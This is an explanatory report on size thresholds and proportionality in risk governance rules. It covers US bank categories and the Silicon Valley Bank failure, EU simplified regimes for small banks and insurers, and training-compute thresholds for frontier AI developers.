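# Size Thresholds and Proportionality in Risk Governance Rules, from Banks to Frontier AI Developers

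## Why rules differ by firm size

Proportionality is the principle that the burden of a rule should match the risk a firm poses. Lawmakers usually judge that risk by the firm's size and complexity, so large banks have more duties than small ones. Much of the thinking comes from prudential regulation, the rules that aim to keep financial firms solvent and limit the damage when one fails. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have since applied the idea to developers of advanced AI.

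These duties concern risk governance, the structures a firm uses to control its own risks. They specify who inside the firm watches for losses and to whom that person reports, whereas capital requirements set how large a loss a bank must be able to absorb.

### What the duties consist of

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, for example, requires every bank holding company (a firm that owns banks) with average assets of $100 billion or more to have a risk committee of its board of directors (eCFR, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, as of July 2026). The committee must have a written charter, and its only job is to approve the firm's risk policies and oversee how managers carry them out. It must meet at least quarterly and record its decisions. Its chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the previous three years, and at least one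 member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

The company must also appoint a chief risk officer, who oversees the setting of risk limits, monitors compliance with them and reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Reporting to both prevents the chief executive from keeping bad news from the board. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. A written framework sets out policies, procedures for spotting new risks, and which manager is responsible for what. Staff who play no part in raising the company's funds must review its liquidity risk (the risk of running out of cash) at least once a year. Internal audit does this kind of independent checking across a whole firm.

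A small bank can do much of the work of risk governance with fewer people. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *High-level considerations on proportionality* (2022), a voluntary guide from the body that sets international bank standards, describes how. A regulator might let a small bank give the chief risk officer's work to another officer, keep an audit committee as its only board committee, or hire outside experts in place of an audit department. The board's responsibility for risk stays the same at any size. The guide also warns that directors and managers of family-owned banks may be close relatives, which makes the case for independent committee members stronger than the bank's size would suggest.

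### Four reasons to ask less of small firms

Compliance has fixed costs, so the same programme takes a larger share of a small firm's income. A small firm also does less damage when it fails, so the rule prevents less harm. Regulators have limited time, and supervising tiny firms leaves them less of it for large ones. Heavy rules can also shield incumbents from competition, because a newcomer must pay for a compliance department before it has enough customers to fund it.

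A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of revenue at a smaller firm. Suppose a risk governance programme costs $5 million a year whatever the size of the firm. It would take 5% of revenue at a firm with $100 million in annual revenue, but only 0.05% at a firm with $10 billion.

Real compliance costs also fall more heavily on smaller firms relative to their size, but less unevenly than that. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) compared 469 US banks. In 2014, banks with under $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their noninterest expenses (running costs other than the interest a bank pays). Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1.8 million, or 2.9%. The larger banks spent about eleven times as much, so compliance is far from a purely fixed cost, but the gap in other running costs was even greater. The researchers also checked confidential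 supervisory ratings of bank management and found no sign that the larger banks spent proportionally less because they were doing a worse job.

*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten years of survey data from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, where Siems is chief economist. The smallest quarter of community banks attributed 11.0% to 15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, depending on the year, while the largest quarter attributed 5.6% to 9.6%. For consulting costs, the ranges were 49.2% to 63.7% for the smallest banks and 18.8% to 30.3% for the largest. The gap in legal costs was statistically significant in only one of the ten years.

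These figures are bankers' own estimates, and bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to estimate high. The "largest" quarter began at just $922 million in assets in 2024, so the figures compare small banks with somewhat larger ones. They also cover all regulatory compliance, of which risk governance is only a part. They support the claim that compliance gets cheaper per dollar with scale, but they don't measure the cost of a risk committee.

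### A cost-benefit test on two banks

A rule that costs a firm 5% of its revenue may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm, so a high cost relative to revenue does not by itself justify an exemption.

Two hypothetical banks, one small and one large, each spend $5 million a year on a governance programme that cuts their yearly chance of failure by one percentage point. The small bank's failure would cost society $100 million, so the programme saves an expected $1 million a year, $4 million less than it costs. The large bank's failure would cost $20 billion, so the same programme saves an expected $200 million a year, forty times its cost.

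Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, a law article of 2004, gives this reasoning a general form. The cost of a rule has a fixed part, FC, and a part that grows with size at some rate α. The benefit grows with size at a rate β. An exemption pays when FC + α × Size is greater than β × Size, which rearranges to:

Size < FC / (β − α)

For the two banks, let size be the cost of failure. Then β is 0.01, α is zero and FC is $5 million, so the programme breaks even at a failure cost of $500 million. If the programme also cost 0.2 cents per dollar of potential loss, α would be 0.002 and the break-even point would rise to $625 million.

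This result depends mostly on the assumption that governance helps both banks equally. If the small bank's controls were so poor that the programme cut its chance of failure by six points, the programme would save $6 million a year and the exemption would be a mistake. The law professor Richard Pierce has made an objection of this type, arguing that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation tries to prevent. Bradford replies that some exemption is still justified, because the benefit of regulating a firm approaches zero as the firm gets smaller, while the fixed cost stays the same. This argument shows that a break-even size exists, but that size could be so low that almost no real firm falls below it. Bradford also finds the case for an exemption more ambiguous once he counts the costs of running it.

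A regulator can also require a lighter programme for small banks. Suppose one costs $400,000 and cuts the small bank's chance of failure by half a percentage point. It would save an expected $500,000 a year, which is more than it costs, whereas the full programme cost more than it saved. This is the argument for tiers, which are groups of firms with the same duties, where the duties increase from one tier to the next.

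Bradford also shows that exempting small firms can preserve a costly industry structure. He imagines five identical firms, each of which would pay 100 to comply with a rule and produce a benefit of 90. An exemption looks right if the firms stay separate. But if they could merge at a cost of 50 and then comply for 350, they would produce a benefit of 450 for a total cost of 400. Bradford counts any lost competition as part of the merger's cost, so the worry about incumbents applies here too. Some evidence supports that worry. Bradford cites a 1986 study of pollution rules by William Brock and David Evans, which found no substantial economies of scale in compliance but large increases in the average size of establishments in the most heavily enforced industries.

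Apart from that merger, the examples so far take each firm's size as given. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) models firms that choose how much to produce knowing where the exemption ends. Each unit of output does some harm, and exempt units do more than regulated ones. Some firms shrink to escape the rule, which can leave society better or worse off. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units that each cause harm of 1, then shrinks to 60 exempt units. Total harm falls from 100 to 90 if each exempt unit causes harm of 1.5, but rises to 120 if each causes harm of 2.

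Kaplow finds that, contrary to the usual intuition, higher compliance costs need not justify a higher exemption. A firm on the verge of shrinking to qualify for the exemption is indifferent between shrinking and staying above the threshold, because what it would save on compliance equals what it would lose in other profit. If it shrinks, the net change for society is the change in harm. The compliance cost therefore cancels out of the calculation for that firm, though it still affects how many firms are near the point of indifference.

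Kaplow adds that exempt firms may cause an outsized share of harm because harmful activity moves to them. Lawsuits also deter them less, since a firm that could never pay a large judgment has little to fear from one. Economists commonly cite this as a reason to regulate before harm occurs, and it applies most strongly to exempt firms.

### Drawing the line

Whoever writes a tiered rule has to pick an indicator, the measured quantity that determines a firm's tier. Ideally the indicator measures what drives the harm, but a proxy may do when that is hard to measure. Bradford suggests that a regulator who cannot easily measure a factory's pollution might use its sales instead, if sales track output and output tracks pollution. For banks the usual indicator is total assets, sometimes alongside derivatives exposure or cross-border business. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision favours indicators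 that anyone can calculate from audited or public figures, because complicated ones are easier to game.

A bright-line threshold is a fixed number that triggers duties automatically when a firm crosses it, such as $100 billion in assets in Regulation YY. The alternative is designation, in which a regulator uses stated criteria to decide that a particular firm or model falls under stricter rules. A bright line lets firms plan, but one based on assets would miss a small bank with a large trading business. Designation can cover such a bank, but it depends on the regulator's judgement. The Basel Committee says supervisors should override the numbers only rarely and on well-documented evidence.

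Bright lines have two well-known side effects. One is the cliff effect, in which a small change in the indicator causes a large jump in duties. A bank holding company that grows from $99 billion to $101 billion must, among other things, start updating its short-term cash-flow projections daily. The jump is smaller than it would otherwise be because the company must already have a risk committee, a duty that begins at $50 billion according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. Companies also get time to adjust. Under the text in the eCFR, a company has until the start of the fifth quarter after it crosses $100 billion to comply with the risk-management rules, and the rules stop applying only after four consecutive quarters below that line.

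An unusual number of firms just below a threshold, known as bunching, is a sign that firms are avoiding it. Economists have found such avoidance in fields as different as French labour law and US securities reporting. The Basel Committee suggests that regulators set thresholds at natural gaps in the distribution of bank sizes, because a threshold in the middle of a cluster separates similar banks and may cause them to move back and forth across it.

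Even a well-placed threshold covers some harmless firms and misses some dangerous ones. Lowering it means missing fewer dangerous firms but covering more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better indicator, or a second indicator used alongside the first, can reduce both errors at once.

The errors rarely cost the same. In the two-bank example, needlessly covering the small bank wastes $4 million a year, while failing to cover the large one forgoes a net $195 million. A low threshold avoids the more expensive error, but small firms are usually far more numerous than large ones. A threshold low enough to cover forty-nine such small banks along with the one large bank would waste $196 million to gain $195 million.

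### Training compute

For AI, the most distinctive indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The relevant AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training uses data to adjust these parameters repeatedly until the model's output improves, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

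Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and a developer multiplies by the number of chips to get the total. About 10,000 such chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in US state laws on frontier AI.

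There is less agreement about which compute to count. Developers refine a model after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can improve it as much as five to twenty times more compute would. They would still count only the main run, partly because refining usually took about 1% as much compute, according to a 2024 estimate. The EU AI Act's recitals, by contrast, include the later work.

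Regulators find compute appealing as a measure because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold tends to exempt small developers even if the rule doesn't mention revenue. But compute is a crude indicator of danger. Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models may be of little concern and some low-compute ones dangerous. They would use the threshold as a first filter, then test the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a model that matches last year's most capable systems may fall below a threshold that those systems exceeded.

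## The 2019 US bank categories and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

A rule can combine several indicators, so that a firm that is small by one measure still faces stricter duties because of another. The United States has sorted its largest banks this way since the end of 2019. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, was in the lowest of the four tiers, and officials still disagree about whether stricter rules would have saved it.

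### From one line to four categories

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for all bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in total assets. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), the final rule that created the present categories, notes that some of the strictest requirements had previously applied only to firms with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. One was the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress.

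In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the general asset threshold for enhanced standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Fed must still run periodic stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, on every bank holding company with $100 billion or more. Publicly traded bank holding companies with $50 billion or more must still have a risk committee. The Fed may apply any of the other enhanced standards to companies between $100 billion and $250 billion if it finds them appropriate for financial stability or for the safety of the banks.

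Some commenters on the Fed's proposals argued that Congress had intended the Act to free nearly all banks under $250 billion from most enhanced standards. Others argued that the Act required no change for banks over $100 billion. The Fed kept enhanced standards for all banks above $100 billion but made them lighter for the smaller ones. The Act therefore allowed relief for a bank of SVB's size, but the Fed largely decided how much.

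The rule, which the Fed adopted in October 2019, has four categories:

- Category I contains the US banks of global systemic importance, which the Fed identifies with a separate score.
- Category II contains other banks with at least $700 billion in total assets, or $75 billion in cross-jurisdictional activity.
- Category III contains the remaining banks with at least $250 billion in total assets, or $75 billion in weighted short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure.
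- Category IV contains every other bank with at least $100 billion in total assets.

### What the five indicators measure

Size is the only indicator that can place a bank in each of the three lower categories. The Federal Reserve (2019) argues that when a larger bank gets into trouble, more customers lose money or services, and the bank has more assets to sell into falling markets. It adds that a larger bank's internal operations are harder to control. Size is also a proxy for complexity, since the correlation between a bank's total assets and its trading assets was over 90% between 2005 and early 2018. Some commenters preferred risk-weighted assets, which count a safe government bond for less than a business loan. The Fed replied that those weights measure credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay, but not the difficulty of running or winding up a large organisation.

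Cross-jurisdictional activity is the sum of what a bank is owed from abroad and what it owes abroad. A bank with a lot of this activity has to raise money in foreign markets and use foreign payment systems. If it fails, national laws may prevent money in one country from covering losses in another. Banks asked the Fed to exclude safe foreign claims, such as deposits at central banks, from the total. The Fed refused because it wanted to measure how complicated a bank's business was, regardless of the quality of its assets.

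Weighted short-term wholesale funding is money that a bank raises mainly from professional lenders and must repay within a year. These lenders usually have no deposit insurance, so they have a reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The Fed averages the amount over twelve months and gives less weight to the more stable kinds of funding.

Nonbank assets are held by subsidiaries that are not banks, such as securities dealers. These subsidiaries may face less regulation than a bank, and trouble in one can make creditors lose confidence in the whole group. Off-balance-sheet exposure covers promises that do not yet appear among a bank's assets, including unused credit lines and derivatives. Companies draw on their credit lines in a crisis, so the bank has to lend more when it may already be under strain.

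The Fed chose $75 billion for the last four indicators because it is a large share of a mid-sized bank's total assets, equal to 75% at a bank with $100 billion and 30% at one with $250 billion. For the $700 billion line, the Fed cited Wachovia, which was in distress and had $780 billion in assets when another bank bought it during the financial crisis. The $100 billion and $250 billion lines come from the 2018 Act. None of these figures marks a point where the danger suddenly increases, and the Wachovia example would support a $600 billion line about as well.

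### Why the Fed rejected a single score

The Fed had also proposed an alternative that used a bank's size and one combined score, based on the method that identifies the Category I banks. Most commenters opposed it. They said that separate indicators were simpler and easier to follow, and that the Fed had calibrated part of the scoring method for the very largest banks. Most of the affected banks already reported the individual indicators, so using them added little paperwork.

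As a matter of principle, the Fed also held that a high value on one indicator should be enough to trigger stricter rules, because each indicator stands for a different type of risk. A weighted average would let low values on other indicators offset a high one. For example, a bank that depended heavily on short-term funding but had no foreign business could get a middling score, although its lack of foreign business has no bearing on whether its lenders will run.

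One drawback of separate thresholds is that a bank can enter Category II or III without first spending time in Category IV. One commenter also challenged the choice of indicators, because only cross-jurisdictional activity and short-term wholesale funding were positively correlated with SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack after a steep fall in share prices. The Fed answered that SRISK assumes a market crash, so it doesn't account for how likely a crisis is or for a single bank failing for its own reasons. That is a fair objection to SRISK, but it doesn't establish that the other three indicators predict trouble.

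### How the duties change

The table lists the duties as the Fed and its fellow regulators adopted them in 2019. The capital rules and the liquidity coverage ratio come from a companion rule that the Fed issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

| Category | Capital | Liquidity | Stress tests | Risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Strictest rules, with a surcharge for systemic importance and a higher leverage requirement | Full liquidity coverage ratio; monthly internal stress tests | Fed test and published company test every year | Required |
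| II | Strictest rules without the surcharge | Same as Category I | Same as Category I | Required |
| III | Simpler risk calculation, plus an extra leverage requirement; bank may leave most unrealised gains and losses out of capital | Full ratio with $75 billion or more in weighted short-term wholesale funding, otherwise 85% of it; monthly internal stress tests | Fed test every year; published company test every other year | Required |
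| IV | Simpler risk calculation without the extra leverage requirement; same choice on unrealised gains and losses | 70% of the ratio with $50 billion or more in weighted short-term wholesale funding, otherwise none; quarterly internal stress tests | Fed test every other year; no company test | Required |

The 2019 rule created large differences between banks in how much liquidity they must hold and how often they are tested. It left the basic structures of risk governance in place for every bank above $100 billion, so the last column is the same in every row.

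A bank with $180 billion in assets would be in Category IV based on size alone, but $80 billion in weighted short-term wholesale funding would put it in Category III, because that exceeds the $75 billion threshold for such funding. It would then have to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio and take the Fed's stress test every year.

The weighting can change this result. The Fed weights certain sweep deposits, which are customers' spare cash that a broker moves automatically into a bank, at 25%. If all $80 billion were sweep deposits of this kind, it would count as only $20 billion. The bank would return to Category IV and, with less than $50 billion in weighted funding, would not have to meet a liquidity coverage ratio.

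### How Silicon Valley Bank grew and failed

SVB served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. When venture capital boomed during the pandemic, its customers deposited the money they raised, and the bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term government-backed securities. These carried little credit risk, so SVB would have looked even smaller measured by risk-weighted assets than by total assets. But the securities lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022.

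As SVB grew, its supervision moved in early 2021 from the Fed's group for regional banks, those with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, to a new team in the group for large banks. SVB entered Category IV later that year, although it already had about $116 billion in assets at the end of 2020. The Fed measures size as an average over four quarters, so a fast-growing bank enters a tier some time after its assets pass the threshold.

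None of the other indicators put SVB in a higher category. Its weighted short-term wholesale funding was below $50 billion, so it didn't have to meet even the reduced liquidity coverage ratio. It could leave unrealised losses on its securities out of its regulatory capital, and it wasn't required to run and publish its own stress test. Because of the transition periods and the two-year cycle, the Fed would not have stress-tested it until 2024.

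According to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, a news agency report of September 2026, 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured and were concentrated among venture-backed technology companies. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion after-tax loss from selling securities and said it would raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's regulator closed it. Together, the actual and expected withdrawals came to about two thirds of the bank's assets.

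None of the five indicators directly measures the share of deposits that are uninsured, the losses that higher interest rates would cause, or how fast a bank is growing. Short-term wholesale funding comes closest, since it is meant to identify funding that might be withdrawn quickly. But SVB's deposits came mostly from ordinary businesses and didn't bring it near the threshold.

The government also treated the failure of this Category IV bank as a threat to the whole financial system. On 12 March officials used an emergency exception to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York bank with about $110 billion in assets. Both banks were below the $250 billion threshold at which the 2018 Act applies enhanced standards to all banks.

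### Whether stricter rules would have helped

The Fed published its first review of the failure on 28 April 2023, under Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review described "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank", as quoted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Barr also blamed the Fed. Banking Dive reported his view that the standards for SVB were too low, that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough, and that the Fed's "tailoring" framework, which fits rules to a bank's size and risk, had not anticipated the contagion.

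The review's most concrete evidence is an estimate of SVB's liquidity under the pre-2019 rules. If the full liquidity coverage ratio had applied, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023.

The estimate depends on which of the old rules would have applied. SVB had less than $250 billion in assets, so it could have been subject to the full ratio only if it had foreign exposure of $10 billion or more. Under the old rules, a bank below both thresholds had to meet only 70% of the full requirement. A bank 17% short of the full requirement has 83% of the liquid assets it needs, which would have been enough to meet the reduced requirement.

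A shortfall of 17% is also small compared with the run. Even a bank that met the full ratio would have struggled to pay out two thirds of its assets in two days. And it could have met the ratio with long-term government bonds, which count as liquid but lose value when rates rise. Selling such securities exposed hidden losses at SVB, which was part of its problem.

The estimate may also understate the effect of stricter rules because it applies the old ratio to a balance sheet that SVB chose when it wasn't subject to that ratio. If SVB had known in 2021 that the ratio applied, it might have kept more cash from the start or noticed earlier that its deposits were prone to run. Failing the ratio in December 2022 would also have given supervisors a clear breach to act on about three months before the run. The ratio would probably have improved the bank's chances, but the numbers don't show that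 it would have prevented the failure.

The evidence that the other missing duties would have made a difference is weaker. An earlier stress test would have helped only if it had included rising interest rates, and the Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had rates falling. The stricter capital rule would have counted only part of SVB's unrealised losses, because it covers only securities classed as available for sale. At the end of 2022 SVB had about $2.5 billion of unrealised losses on those securities and about $15 billion on securities it said it would hold to maturity.

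SVB also failed to meet a requirement that tailoring had not changed. The Fed's rules required a bank of its size to have a chief risk officer, but SVB went without one for about eight months in 2022. Moving the bank to a higher category would have added liquidity and stress-testing requirements, but the chief risk officer requirement already applied.

### The dispute over supervision

Michelle Bowman, who later succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, commissioned a second review from an outside firm, Starling. The Fed's notice, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, criticised the first review as hurried, limited in scope and done by internal staff. Starling's initial findings, which Bowman presented in September 2026, place most of the official blame on slow supervisors.

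According to *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs, supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. They were slow to act partly because staff thought it safer to do nothing than to act without certainty, and partly because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Starling found that the delay was not caused by the 2018 changes or by any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who had overseen tailoring. Quarles had left that post in October 2021.

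The supervisory record supports the claim that officials had enough information to act. Blockworks, citing the 2023 review, reported that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, compared with about ten at other banks. In November 2022 supervisors issued another finding and said they planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman concluded from this that more findings do not amount to better supervision.

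The two reviews give different reasons for the staff's hesitation. The first found that the Fed's changes had lowered standards and encouraged "a less assertive supervisory approach", quoted in Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*. Staff told its investigators they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. Starling describes the caution as a longstanding part of the Fed's culture.

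The timing is inconclusive. Quarles left five months before March 2022, so he could not have told staff to hold back once the problems were clear. But habits and procedures can outlast the person who introduced them, and the 2019 rule remained in force. Staff could also have been cautious for years before 2018 and become more so afterward.

Starling's finding is only that tailoring did not cause the delays in supervision. It does not settle whether tailoring left SVB with too little liquidity, and a bank can suffer from both light rules and slow supervisors. The Fed's notice had asked Starling to look for shortcomings in supervision, so its main conclusions unsurprisingly concern them.

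There are also reasons to treat the findings as provisional. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman announced them. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first part as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already called for an investigation into the choice of Starling because of its connections to Quarles, and she said the findings appeared to "rewrite history". Barr had a stake in the answer too, because he was reviewing rules that a predecessor had made.

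The evidence so far suggests that tailoring made the failure more likely but was not enough to cause it. Bank managers took the interest-rate risk, and supervisors had about a year to force a change. Because of the lighter rules, SVB had no required liquidity ratio to meet and entered the run with fewer liquid assets than it might otherwise have had. The strength of this conclusion depends largely on what SVB's balance sheet would have looked like under stricter rules, which nobody can observe.

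The Fed has since begun requiring monthly reports through which examiners can take concerns directly to senior supervisors. In October 2026 Bowman announced that the Fed would organise supervision into five regions instead of the current twelve districts, partly in response to the SVB findings, according to Legal 500's *Restructuring Of Federal Reserve’s Supervisory Function Announced In Speech* (2026).

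### Changes proposed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026) summarises three changes to capital rules that the banking agencies proposed in March 2026. One would reverse part of the relief that SVB enjoyed by requiring certain large banks, after a transition period, to count unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital. The 2019 rules already required this of banks in Categories I and II, so the change would affect those in Categories III and IV. The same proposal would lower some capital requirements for lending, particularly mortgage lending.

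These rules were not yet final at the start of December. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reports that the Fed told a court in November that they were still pending. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to finalise its main capital package shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). By then, the agencies had finished a smaller change for community banks, which since July 2026 have been able to use a simplified capital test with a minimum of 8% instead of 9%.

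The Fed is also considering raising the category thresholds. In 2019 it declined to index them to inflation or economic growth, because automatic changes would make the rule more complicated and less certain. It promised periodic reviews instead. On 7 January 2026 Bowman suggested updating the thresholds in line with nominal GDP, the value of the economy's output at current prices. A bank that grew only as fast as the economy would then stay in the same category.

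Risk Quantum, a data service of the trade publication Risk.net, estimated in *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* that the thresholds would rise by 41.8%. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, the $250 billion threshold $355 billion and the $700 billion threshold $993 billion. Five banks would leave Category III, and Synchrony and Flagstar would fall below the lowest threshold. In a later analysis, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, Walker (2026) named Deutsche Bank's US business and American Express among the biggest beneficiaries.

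The $75 billion thresholds would rise to about $106 billion if the Fed adjusted them by the same percentage. The hypothetical bank with $180 billion in assets and $80 billion in weighted short-term wholesale funding would then drop from Category III to Category IV. If the $50 billion funding threshold also rose, to about $71 billion, the bank would need to meet only 70% of the liquidity coverage ratio instead of all of it, even though its funding would be no safer.

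With $211 billion in assets, SVB would still have been in Category IV under the higher thresholds, but it would have reached that category later and spent more of its fastest growth under lighter rules.

The Fed's plan had become more definite by September. Four people with knowledge of it told Reuters that the top threshold would move closer to $1 trillion, and that some duties that now start at $100 billion would start nearer $150 billion (*US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say*, 2026). Three of them expected a formal proposal before the end of the year. Banks say that crossing the $100 billion threshold can cost tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting.

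In her December testimony, Bowman described a proposal, still in development, to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in regulations that belong only to the Fed every five years. This could change only part of the category system, because the Fed shares the capital and liquidity coverage rules with two other agencies.

Under the 2018 Act, the Fed may drop most of the enhanced standards for a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but it must still run periodic stress tests on the bank, and the bank must still have a risk committee if it is publicly traded. Unless Congress changes the Act, a publicly traded bank with $120 billion in assets could lose its special liquidity duties under the new plan but would still face stress tests and need a risk committee.

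## Simplified rules for small banks and insurers in Europe

The Federal Reserve's categories begin at $100 billion in assets. The European Union sets a much lower threshold of €5 billion. A bank below it can follow simpler versions of some rules if it also meets eight other conditions. EU law calls such a bank a "small and non-complex institution". Legislators created the category in 2019 by amending the Capital Requirements Regulation, the main EU law on the capital and liquid assets that banks must hold. They added the other conditions because size alone does not determine how risky a bank is.

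Most European banks qualify for the simplified rules. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes much of the detail of bank rules, found in its *Study of the Cost of Compliance with Supervisory Reporting Requirements* (2021) that 2,792 of the 4,501 banks in the European Economic Area qualified, or 62%. The data were mostly from the end of 2018. These banks held only 11% of bank assets, though in Germany their share was a third.

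### The nine conditions

The definition is in Article 4(1)(145) of the regulation, and the legal database Better Regulation carries a copy. A bank must meet every one of these conditions:

- It is not a "large institution", a group that includes systemically important banks, the three biggest banks in each member state and any bank with at least €30 billion in assets.
- Its total assets averaged €5 billion or less over the previous four years. A member state may set a lower limit.
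- It has no duty to plan for its own rescue or winding-up, or only a simplified one.
- Its trading book, which holds positions taken for short-term gain, is no larger than 5% of its assets and no larger than €50 million.
- Its derivatives held for trading are at most 2% of its total on- and off-balance-sheet assets, and all its derivatives at most 5%.
- More than 75% of its assets and liabilities are with counterparties in the European Economic Area.
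- It does not use internal models to calculate its requirements, apart from some models developed by its parent group.
- It has not told its supervisor that it objects to the status.
- Its supervisor has not decided to refuse the status because of the bank's size, interconnectedness, complexity or risk profile.

A bank with €3 billion in assets and a €60 million trading book would not qualify for the simplified rules. The trading book is only 2% of its assets, but it exceeds the €50 million limit.

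In the United States, one high indicator is enough to move a bank into a stricter category. The EU test has much the same effect, since a bank must meet every condition to get the lighter treatment. The main difference is that EU supervisors can exclude a bank that passes every numerical test. The EU definition therefore combines fixed thresholds with a form of designation, whereas the US categories use only fixed thresholds.

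The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) has encouraged national supervisors to use this power. It recommended that, in certain cases lasting more than four quarters, they reassess whether a bank should still count as small, based on its risk profile.

The veto matters most for fast-growing banks, because the asset limit applies to a four-year average. A bank whose assets grew from €2 billion to €3 billion, €5 billion and then €8 billion would still count as small, with an average of €4.5 billion. The average that delayed Silicon Valley Bank's entry into Category IV covered only four quarters.

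### What the status changes

*Simplification of Regulations for Small Banks in Europe and the United States* (2026), by KZBS, the association of Poland's cooperative banks, describes the main relief. A small bank may use a simpler method to calculate its net stable funding ratio, which compares its long-term funding with the assets that require it. It may also use simpler calculations for market risk and for the risk that the other party to a derivative defaults. Supervisors follow simplified procedures when they assess how changes in interest rates would affect a small bank's loans and deposits.

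The status also reduces paperwork. According to the EBA, small banks report about a tenth as many data points to supervisors as large banks do. They publish less too, and those without listed securities mostly have to disclose a set of key figures once a year.

A small bank must still meet the central requirements: the risk-weighted capital ratio, the leverage ratio (minimum capital relative to total assets, whatever their risk) and the liquidity coverage ratio.

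National supervisors provide some of the relief in risk governance, using the EU definition. In November 2024 the German supervisor, BaFin, allowed small banks to skip reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has failed and works back to possible causes. They may also run one liquidity stress test a year instead of three, and update unchanged parts of their risk reports annually instead of quarterly. KZBS reports that BaFin expected about 950 institutions to benefit, three quarters of the German total.

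### Board risk committees

Under a separate test in the Capital Requirements Directive, the companion law on governance, a bank must have a board risk committee if it is "significant" in its size, internal organisation and the nature, scope and complexity of its activities. The committee's members must be non-executive directors who can understand and monitor the bank's risk strategy. A supervisor may let a bank that is not significant combine this committee with its audit committee.

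The directive sets no asset threshold for significance. Under EBA guidelines, every systemically important bank is significant, and national law or the supervisor can add others. The US rule, by contrast, uses a fixed asset threshold.

A bank can therefore be too large for the small-bank category without being significant. If a plain lender grew to an average of €8 billion in assets, it would have to use the full funding calculation and report more data, but it might still not need a separate risk committee. It would need an independent risk-management function either way. If its scale did not justify a dedicated head of risk, another senior person could do the job, as long as they had no conflict of interest.

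The ECB uses "significant" in another sense, for the banks it supervises directly. In 2022 a bank asked the EBA whether a member of a group that was significant in this sense could still count as small and non-complex. The EBA rejected the question, saying its guidance was not needed.

### Small insurers

Insurers will get a similar category, the "small and non-complex undertaking", on 30 January 2027. Directive (EU) 2025/2 creates it by amending the Solvency II Directive, the EU's main prudential law for insurers. To qualify, an insurer must meet the criteria for two consecutive financial years and notify its supervisor, which can oppose the classification.

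For life insurance, the insurer's technical provisions (the money it sets aside for future claims) may not exceed €1 billion, and its loss from a standard interest-rate shock may not exceed 5% of those provisions. For other insurance, annual premiums may not exceed €100 million, and no more than 30% of them may come from certain specialised lines, such as marine, aviation and credit insurance. Claims and expenses must also average less than 100% of premiums over three years, so the insurer must make money on the policies it writes. Further limits apply to business in other member states and to less conventional investments.

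Two of these criteria cover weaknesses that the numerical limits for banks do not. An insurer with heavy interest rate exposure or persistent underwriting losses is excluded automatically, but a bank with similar problems keeps its small status unless the supervisor intervenes.

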